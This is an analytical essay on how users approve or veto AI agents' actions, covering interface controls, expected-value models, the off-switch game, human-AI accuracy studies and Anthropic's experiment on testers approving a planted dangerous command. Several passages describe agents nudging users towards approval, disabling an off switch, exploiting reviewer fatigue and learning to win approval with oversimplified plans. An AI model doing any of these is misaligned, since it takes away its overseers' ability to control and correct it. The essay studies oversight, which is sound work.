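A user acting as a consultant may have more influence than one acting as an approver, despite having fewer binding votes. Before writing a report, an agent might ask a consultant what they want from it. With an approver, the agent proposes an informal document in bullet points and asks for confirmation. If the approver refuses, the agent offers other formats, so the approver can block a format but the agent still chooses the options.

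An approver's power also depends on the agent asking at the right moments. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may struggle to recognise which actions are consequential. If it fails to recognise one, the user doesn't get to vote on it. Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" poses risks similar to those of an agent that can earn it alone.

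An approver doesn't have to be a person, either. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A traveller's assistant might hire a booking agent and approve its purchases. No human would then vote on the transaction, even if the booking agent asked for consent every time.

Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level of autonomy by first running it on a set of tasks without human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as fully autonomous. If not, a user steps in with simple approvals and rejections, then with fuller consultation, until the agent succeeds. The first round would be a good way to find out whether the agent treats silence as consent, because an agent that needs consent should stall when nobody answers. But an agent could also fail that round because it is bad at the tasks, and the test would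 then give it a lower level of autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability.

### Controls in agent products

A different team, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), examined the controls in 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. The systems included the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, general agents such as ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and several research prototypes. The team collected screenshots, grouped the controls by function and identified six design patterns. They do not report how many systems had each pattern, so the survey is better evidence of what designers had built by 2025 than of what most users had.

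Some systems displayed the agent's reasoning, plan and actions step by step. This gives the user information but no vote, unless she can also edit the plan before the agent starts, as some allowed.

Some systems also let the user interrupt the agent or take over from it, which amounts to a veto or an override. Users of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, could take control by hovering over its browser window, and ChatGPT Agent had a menu option for the same purpose. In Cocoa, a research prototype, users could assign each step to themselves or to the agent. Feng, Kim and colleagues note that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent stops at once or finishes its current step. If that step is a payment and the agent finishes it, the payment goes through despite the interruption.

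On sensitive sites such as banks, Operator and ChatGPT Agent entered a "watch mode", in which they stopped taking their regular screenshots and required the user to supervise them directly. This protected privacy and gave the user a chance to intervene, but the user could look at the screen without following what was happening. Feng, Kim and colleagues compare watch mode to the rule that Tesla drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which does not guarantee that they pay attention.

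Some systems let users set standing rules. Cursor had an "auto-run" setting that let the agent approve its own actions, but the user's rules overrode this setting. If a rule is vague, the agent must judge what it covers. Feng, Kim and colleagues also warn that when an agent does ask for approval, it might subtly nudge people towards giving it.

Users of some systems could also inspect and correct the agent's memory of them. A traveller who deletes "prefers early flights" is advising the assistant on future bookings, since it may still recommend an early flight.

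The remaining pattern was the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect. It gives the user no vote, though a user warned that the agent's activity had leaked out of it would know when to intervene. Many systems showed that the agent was working in a sandbox, but few showed whether the sandbox was still secure.

In all these products, the developer decides which controls to build. Cheng and Cheng propose moving approvals into a separate service that many agents could share. An agent would send the service its proposed action, the context, its confidence and any constraints. The service would find the right person to ask and return that person's answer to the agent. A company could then set one rule for payments and apply it to every agent, instead of relying on each application to request approval.

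Feng, Kim and colleagues propose that regulators require the controls themselves, starting with those that companies have least reason to provide, such as a display of the sandbox's condition. Developers already have reason to offer many of the controls because they make agents easier to use, but could also remove them for convenience or because a trial version without them did better.

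## When a human vote improves a decision

A developer may be right to remove an approval step if a trial version did better without it. Each request takes some of the user's time, and users sometimes refuse things they would have been glad to have. If better decisions are the only aim, the step is worth keeping only when the mistakes it prevents do more harm than the mistakes it causes and the trouble of asking combined. We can use simple arithmetic to see when that is likely, and doing so also reveals a flaw in how premise (2) counts errors.

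### What a perfect judge is worth

Let U be an action's worth to the user, with doing nothing worth 0. U is unknown, but the assistant can assign a probability to each of its possible values. E[U] is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. An assistant that has to decide alone should act if E[U] is above 0 and otherwise do nothing. On average, this gives the user max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0.

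Now suppose the assistant can ask someone who always knows whether the action is good for her. She approves it when U is positive and refuses when U is negative, so the average result is E[max(U, 0)]. The value of asking her is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, consulting a perfect judge never makes a decision worse. She can always give the answer the assistant would have chosen alone, and she will choose a different one only if it is better.

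Suppose the flight assistant has found a seat that suits the traveller with probability 0.9. A suitable booking is worth 10 to her, and an unsuitable one costs her 50 because the airline gives no refunds. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the assistant asks first and she stops every bad booking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so her vote adds 5.

The user's vote becomes more valuable as the possible loss from a bad booking grows, then levels off. If the loss were 90, the assistant acting alone could expect to gain nothing, and her vote would add the full 9. If the loss were 150, a sensible assistant would never book without asking, and her vote would still add 9, but now by letting good bookings through.

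### A judge who makes mistakes

Real travellers misread departure times and overlook baggage rules. Let c be the share of bad bookings that the traveller catches, and f the share of good ones that she wrongly stops. In the original example, the good bookings now bring in 9(1 − f) and the bad ones cost 5(1 − c). Asking is therefore worth 4 + 5c − 9f, compared with 4 for booking without her, so it pays only if

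5c > 9f + the cost of asking.

Wrong refusals matter so much here because most bookings are good. If a traveller catches half the bad bookings, her vote does harm once she wrongly stops more than about 28% of the good ones, even if asking her is no burden. If she approves everything, c and f are both 0 and her vote adds only the burden of asking.

A more careful traveller might review 100 bookings, 90 good and 10 bad, and stop 8 of the bad ones and 9 of the good ones. She would have added more errors than she corrected, so premise (2) as stated is false of her. But the corrections would save her 400 and the mistakes would cost her only 90, leaving her 3.1 better off per booking. Premise (2) should therefore compare how much harm the errors do, not how many there are. Someone who fixes twenty bad seat choices but blocks the last flight home before a funeral satisfies the original premise,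 even though that one mistake does more harm than the twenty corrections prevent.

The same calculation can help in choosing between consent and a veto. Suppose this traveller sees only half of the assistant's messages. The bookings she judges are worth 7.1 each. If the assistant needs her consent, the bookings she misses are worth 0, so the average is 3.55, which is lower than with no vote. If she has a veto instead, the assistant goes ahead with the bookings she misses, which are worth 4 each, and the average is 5.55.

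If a bad booking instead loses 150, consent becomes the better arrangement, averaging 2.55 against −0.45 for a veto. A veto is therefore better when the action would be worth taking without the user, and consent is better otherwise. This assumes that the user is equally careful under both arrangements and that the assistant's probabilities are right. An overconfident assistant would rely on a veto when it should wait for consent.

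### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built a similar calculation into office software. Shneiderman and Maes had been debating whether software should act on its own initiative, and *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes his attempt to combine their approaches. His program, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

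The rule is to do nothing, ask or act, whichever has the highest expected value. If the user certainly wants the service, acting is best and asking is a little worse. If she certainly doesn't, acting is the worst choice and asking is much better. As the probability that she wants the service rises, the best choice therefore typically changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

This example applies Horvitz's rule to the flight assistant, with a gain of 10, a loss of 50 and a penalty of 1 for each request. The percentages below are the assistant's estimates of the chance that a booking is good.

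| Who answers | Do nothing | Ask | Book without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | Below 10% | 10% to 98% | Above 98% |
| A traveller who catches 80% of bad bookings and stops 10% of good ones | Below 58% | 58% to 95% | Above 95% |

The traveller's mistakes narrow the range from both ends. Below 58%, so many proposed bookings are bad that the ones she misses outweigh the good ones she approves. Above 95%, there are too few bad bookings for her to catch.

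These thresholds should change with the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the software should be more certain before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the software can act on a lower probability. LookOut let users set the two thresholds, so they could decide in advance when they would get a vote.

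LookOut could also do just part of the task. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A flight assistant could similarly hold a seat for an hour without paying for it. Horvitz reports studies of when users wanted the calendar to appear, but no trial of whether his rule left them better off than a simpler one. The rule also depends on the program's estimate of the probability, and if that estimate is overconfident, the program won't ask the user.

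### The off-switch game

LookOut's users could always dismiss it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that could take away the user's vote would have a reason to leave it in place.

In the off-switch game, a robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait, so that a person can allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

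If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's incentive to wait equals the value of asking derived above. In the flight example, waiting beats acting at once by 5 and beats switching off by 9, so the incentive is the smaller figure, 5. The robot has no reason to stop her from using the switch, because she will press it only when that is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value.

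A robot's incentive to defer to a person depends on its uncertainty about what she wants. If it is certain, it learns nothing from her decision, so even a small chance that she will choose wrongly gives it a reason to bypass her. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool is certain enough about what it should do, and nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch it off.

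They model the cases in between with a person who chooses correctly more often when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β at 10, the traveller would stop 27% of good bookings but catch more than 99% of bad ones, and her vote would add about 2.5. With β at 50, she would stop 45% of the good ones and catch only 73% of the bad, and the assistant would do slightly better without her.

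When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and she responds to what is good for her. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

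It is optimistic to assume that people make the fewest mistakes when the stakes are highest. The Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator approved conflicts because they had not noticed them, and danger does not make a conflict easier to notice. If the worst bookings are also the hardest to recognise, c could be lowest in the cases where the model sets it highest.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot that could learn this in some other way might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want is not much use to them. The game shows what a machine with the right goal and an appropriate degree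 of uncertainty would have reason to do, but it is not evidence that any existing agent reasons this way.

### Votes on matters of fact

A decision may also depend on a fact, such as whether the traveller will make a connection. In that case, the assistant's answer and the traveller's answer are both evidence about the fact, and the task is to combine them.

The best way to do so has been known since 1982, when Nitzan and Paroush published a rule for weighting experts' votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate it. If the experts' answers are independent, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each expert is right with a known probability p, then each vote should have the weight

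ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds, which is how independent pieces of evidence combine.

An assistant that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a traveller who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, so the assistant wins every disagreement. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the assistant will be right in 83% of those. If the traveller overrode the assistant whenever they disagreed, their joint accuracy would be 80%, the same as hers alone. It would take three such travellers, all agreeing, to outvote the assistant, and they would have to judge independently rather than, for example, rely on the same faulty timetable.

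Under fixed weights, the less accurate judge contributes nothing, but that judge can improve the decision when confidence varies from case to case. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 59% of the time on the rest, which still averages 95%. Its weight on the hard questions is only 0.36. If the traveller remains 80% accurate on those, letting her decide them raises overall accuracy to 97.1%. Her confidence can vary too. She may be a poor judge of connections in general but nearly certain about the airport she uses every month.

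Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined human and machine judgments on two tasks, classifying images and predicting the outcomes of neuroscience studies. They weighted each judgment by its confidence and found that adding people's judgments consistently improved the result, even when the people were less accurate than the machines. They identify two requirements: confidence must track accuracy, and people and machines must find different cases difficult. However, a formula combined the judgments, so the people did not have to decide when to defer.

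### Sending people only some of the cases

When an AI's confidence varies, a simple approach is to let it decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a test in which people and an AI rated whether statements were factually correct. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. When people decided only the cases in which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, accuracy rose to 89.3%. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on that exact cut-off, but it was only 1.6 percentage points.

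*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found only limited gains from such methods. The AI was often much more accurate than people, its confidence was a poor guide to which cases people would judge better, and many of the examples it got wrong were also hard for people. In two of the tasks, human and AI errors were more complementary. Giving people help from the AI did not solve the problem either. On the low-confidence cases, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, and people's votes could have improved the decision, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

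Learning to defer replaces the fixed cut-off with a rule that the system learns from examples. The training data must contain both the correct answers and the answers that people gave, so that the system can estimate how likely it and the person each are to be right about a new case. It hands the case over when the person's advantage outweighs the burden of consulting her. If several people are available, it can also learn whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test that used pictures with random noise added and three simulated experts, each knowledgeable about different kinds of object. Each consultation carried a small penalty. The algorithm learned to send pictures to the more suitable experts. Similarly, a flight assistant might learn to consult the traveller about connections at her usual airport but not about baggage rules.

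Deferring still leaves the whole decision to either the person or the machine. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows why this can be a mistake, using an artificial task in which the machine and the person each get a different clue. Neither clue alone determines the answer, so the best method has to combine them. Similarly, if the traveller knows that her knee is bad and the assistant has data showing that the gates are a kilometre apart, either one deciding alone may book a connection she can't make.

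### What the experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. These yielded 370 comparisons.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a value near 0.2 is small and one near 0.5 is medium. A positive value in the table means the combination did better.

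| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

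People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. So when the AI was the better judge, people's changes to its answers did more harm than good on average. When people were the better judges, they did better with the AI's help than either did alone. For tasks with a measurable score, premise (2) is therefore roughly true when the user is better than the system and false when the system is better.

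Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. With fixed weights, the two could have reached at most 81%, by always following the person. To reach 90%, people must have chosen well when to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

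Creative tasks seem more promising, though the gain was based on 34 comparisons and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a clear difference overall. Results varied greatly between studies, so the average effect of −0.23 is a poor predictor for any particular product. The analysis also deliberately excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, where a combination might help most.

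*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. A larger successor, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, gives little support to the idea that combinations were improving. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

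The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Removing outliers shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the result points in the same direction as the earlier, conventional review. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies, and humans working with a model did not always beat the model alone.

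These experiments may underestimate people because they give participants little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first review. A typical study had one session, no practice, a median of 30 trials, and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies gave such feedback, and their estimated g was 0.12, compared with −0.17 for the rest, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

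No study had varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. If feedback does help, people in ordinary use mostly get it on their approvals, not their refusals. A traveller who approves a bad connection finds out at the gate, but one who refuses a good connection almost never learns that she would have made it, so she has little chance to reduce f.

### Better systems and the user's vote

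The experiments suggest an objection to giving users any say. As systems improve, the AI will be the better judge on more tasks, and the user's vote will increasingly be noise. In one lie-detection experiment, reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the flight assistant improves until 99% of its bookings are good. Asking now helps only if 0.5c exceeds 9.9f plus the cost of asking. The careful traveller who catches 80% of bad bookings and stops 10% of good ones used to add 3.1 per booking. With the same accuracy, she would now subtract about 0.6, because there are fewer bad bookings for her to catch. To do no harm, she could wrongly stop at most 4% of the good ones.

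This holds only if the remaining mistakes are no more costly than the old ones. If a bad booking now costs 500, because the assistant has eliminated the trivial errors but not the disastrous ones, her vote is again worth about 3. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where people may be worth including if they prevent rare but terrible errors, even though the AI is more accurate on average. That is a reason to ask people about the actions that could go badly wrong rather than about every action. This reasoning also assumes that people can catch errors they rarely see.

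Votes also express preferences, which the comparison with two witnesses doesn't cover. The assistant may know better than the traveler whether she will make the connection, but she usually has better evidence about whether she would rather risk it than spend the night in a hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute a machine's reason to defer to its uncertainty about what a person wants, together with the assumption that she chooses effectively. Most of the experiments scored people against a correct answer or a measure of quality, so they provide little evidence about votes that express preferences.

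The reply is sound, but it becomes a weaker reason for a vote as the assistant's predictions improve. An assistant that has watched the traveller for five years may predict her choices so well that asking her adds little. People can also be wrong about what they will want tomorrow. If a vote matters only as evidence of preferences, a good enough prediction could replace it. *Metis AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that in some work the person's judgment, relationships and accountability are part of the task itself. This is plausible for a decision such as whether to miss a sister's wedding, where predicting the traveller's choice perfectly would not be the same as making it for her. But the claim is about who should decide, so measuring the accuracy of predictions could not confirm or refute it.

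For most bookings, a designer can separate the question of how risky an option is from the question of whether the traveller will accept that risk. If the assistant only asks her to approve a fifty-minute connection and she says no, it can't tell whether she thinks she would miss the flight or is just unwilling to take the chance. It could instead tell her that she has an 85% chance of making the connection and ask whether that is good enough. She may still have information about the airport that the assistant lacks, so she needs a way to dispute the estimate.

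## What people do when asked to approve

The earlier calculations assumed that a careful traveller would catch 80% of bad bookings. To catch a mistake, people have to notice it and understand it, and supervising a machine can make them worse at both.

### Why monitoring is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to human operators, who had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that both tasks require skills that operators maintain mainly by running the plant themselves.

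Taking over from a computer requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. Physical skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the computer may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

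Knowledge also fades, because people find it easier to recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would never get to learn that way. Even an expert needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency may have to act at once.

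Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers can make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

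Even a fully attentive operator cannot check each of a computer's decisions as it happens, because a plant uses the computer for decisions it makes better or faster than a person. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to tell which of them to accept. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task.

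A traveller who has let an assistant choose her flights for three years has a milder version of the plant operator's problem. She may no longer know how long it takes to change terminals in Frankfurt or which fares are refundable, so she has less to check the next booking against. Unlike the operator, who can stop watching, she has to answer each request, but she may tap "approve" with no more thought than it takes to copy numbers into a log.

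### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Bainbridge drew on earlier experiments and examples from industry, and did not measure how quickly operators lost their skills at work. A study of colonoscopies came closer to measuring this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

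*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compares only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

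The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than their rate before it was introduced.

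Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their rates had been unusually high by chance in the previous three months. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

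Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier doctors might have been more tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

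A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

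| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's rate at the end differed significantly from its rate at the start. The trial could have missed a modest decline, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This difference in design could reconcile the results, because the Polish drop, if it was real, may have been temporary. Doctors used to seeing a box around each polyp might search less carefully when the AI is off for a day, then go back to their old habits once it has gone for good.

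### One dangerous command among many

The Polish doctors were working without the machine, whereas people who approve an agent's actions see its proposal and have to notice when it is bad. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had many chances to do this because it asked by default before it wrote any file or ran any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A command is a line of text that tells a computer to do something, which may be as harmless as listing files or as serious as deleting a database.

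Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people check these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

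Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated check that Anthropic had developed to replace these approval requests blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table below combines these totals with Anthropic's figures for how often the testers and the check disagreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped the command** | 137 | 6 |
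| **Tester approved the command** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, while the check alone would have stopped 937. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Automation bias and approval fatigue could explain why so many testers approved the dangerous command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests for permission. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. That decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain why about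 83% approved the command early on. Limiting the number of requests would therefore solve only part of the problem. Some testers may have trusted the agent too much, and others may not have understood the command or cared what it did.

The testers had little reason to care, since the code was not theirs and they would not have to repair any damage. A developer working on her own company's database might read more closely. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment shows how often the group caught it but not whether some people are consistently good at this. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it had a commercial reason to make that product less dependent on users' approval. Anthropic does not report how often the check or the testers blocked harmless commands during the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

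People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from Yan's figures, people who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones, while an automated reviewer stopped about 54%.

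The tasks were easier to understand than shell commands, and the requests described them in plain language. Participants also faced only 18 requests, more than a third of which were for overreaching actions, so they had less time to tire and more reason to stay alert. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how people check requests in general, and applies best to long sessions of technical requests that are nearly all harmless. But Yan's participants still approved about 40% of the actions they had not asked for, although some may have liked what the agent proposed.

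### Whether such a vote is worth having

In the original flight example, asking was worthwhile only if 5c exceeded 9f plus the penalty for asking, where c is the share of bad actions that the user catches and f is the share of good ones she wrongly stops. Suppose the traveller catches bad bookings as rarely as the testers caught the dangerous command, 13.6% of the time. Then 5c is 0.68. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests in ordinary use, and if f is also 3%, 9f is 0.27. Her vote would add 0.41 before the penalty for asking, which is less than the penalty of 1 per request in the earlier table. If c fell to 5%, her vote would do slightly more harm than good even with no penalty for asking.

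But the flight example assumes that one booking in ten is bad. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer, and can do much more damage. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to answer. Someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands will stop about one in every 7,350 requests, which take about ten hours to answer. Ten hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend saving a company's customer records, but far too long to spend saving a folder that the user could restore in a minute.

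Once an automated check is available, the benefit of asking people depends on how many dangerous commands they would stop that the check would allow. In Anthropic's experiment, that was 6 in 1,053. On the same assumptions, users would spend about 244 hours answering requests for each additional dangerous command they stopped. Few commands are dangerous enough to justify that much time, so asking about every command makes little sense if the check works as well in practice as it did in the experiment.

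### What users do in ordinary sessions

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are judging the requests, because someone who judged every request correctly would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe.

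The same people reject far more often when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, turning down 39% of plans. A plan is easier to read than a series of commands, and it lets users object to the aim as well as the method. A rejected plan may have been dangerous, or it may have been a sound way to build something the user did not want. The rejection rate therefore shows that people take part in these decisions, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch.

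Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

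Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. An agent that turns past approvals into standing rules could mistake this carelessness for trust. Attackers may also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to hide a harmful action behind an innocent summary.

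Experienced users still supervise, but they approve fewer steps in advance. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop supervision.

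This could be a sensible adaptation, but we can't conclude from the numbers that experienced users catch more mistakes. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Users also interrupted Claude for various reasons. Of those Anthropic identified, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. And someone who steps in only after a problem appears can't prevent immediate damage.

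### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think these problems reinforce themselves, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent's user has to pursue her own goal while following a long stream of plans, tool calls and explanations, most of which require no action from her. She pays less attention, loses track of what the agent is doing and gets less practice at the task. As the agent becomes more capable, she becomes less prepared for the rare case in which she has to step in.

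The claim is that people lose both attention and skill, and the evidence for lost attention is better. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within a single session, and a break might reverse it. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experienced people lose skill at all. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but that is a different task from overseeing an agent. People who learn a job with AI from the start may be at greater risk of lacking skill, because they may never acquire the knowledge that experienced overseers rely on.

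They also describe how poor oversight could make the agents themselves worse:

1. A tired user approves a plan because its explanation reads well.
2. The developer counts her approval as a success when training or evaluating the agent.
3. The agent becomes better at winning approval, for example through confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
4. Those summaries and plans are harder to scrutinise, so users approve even more of them.

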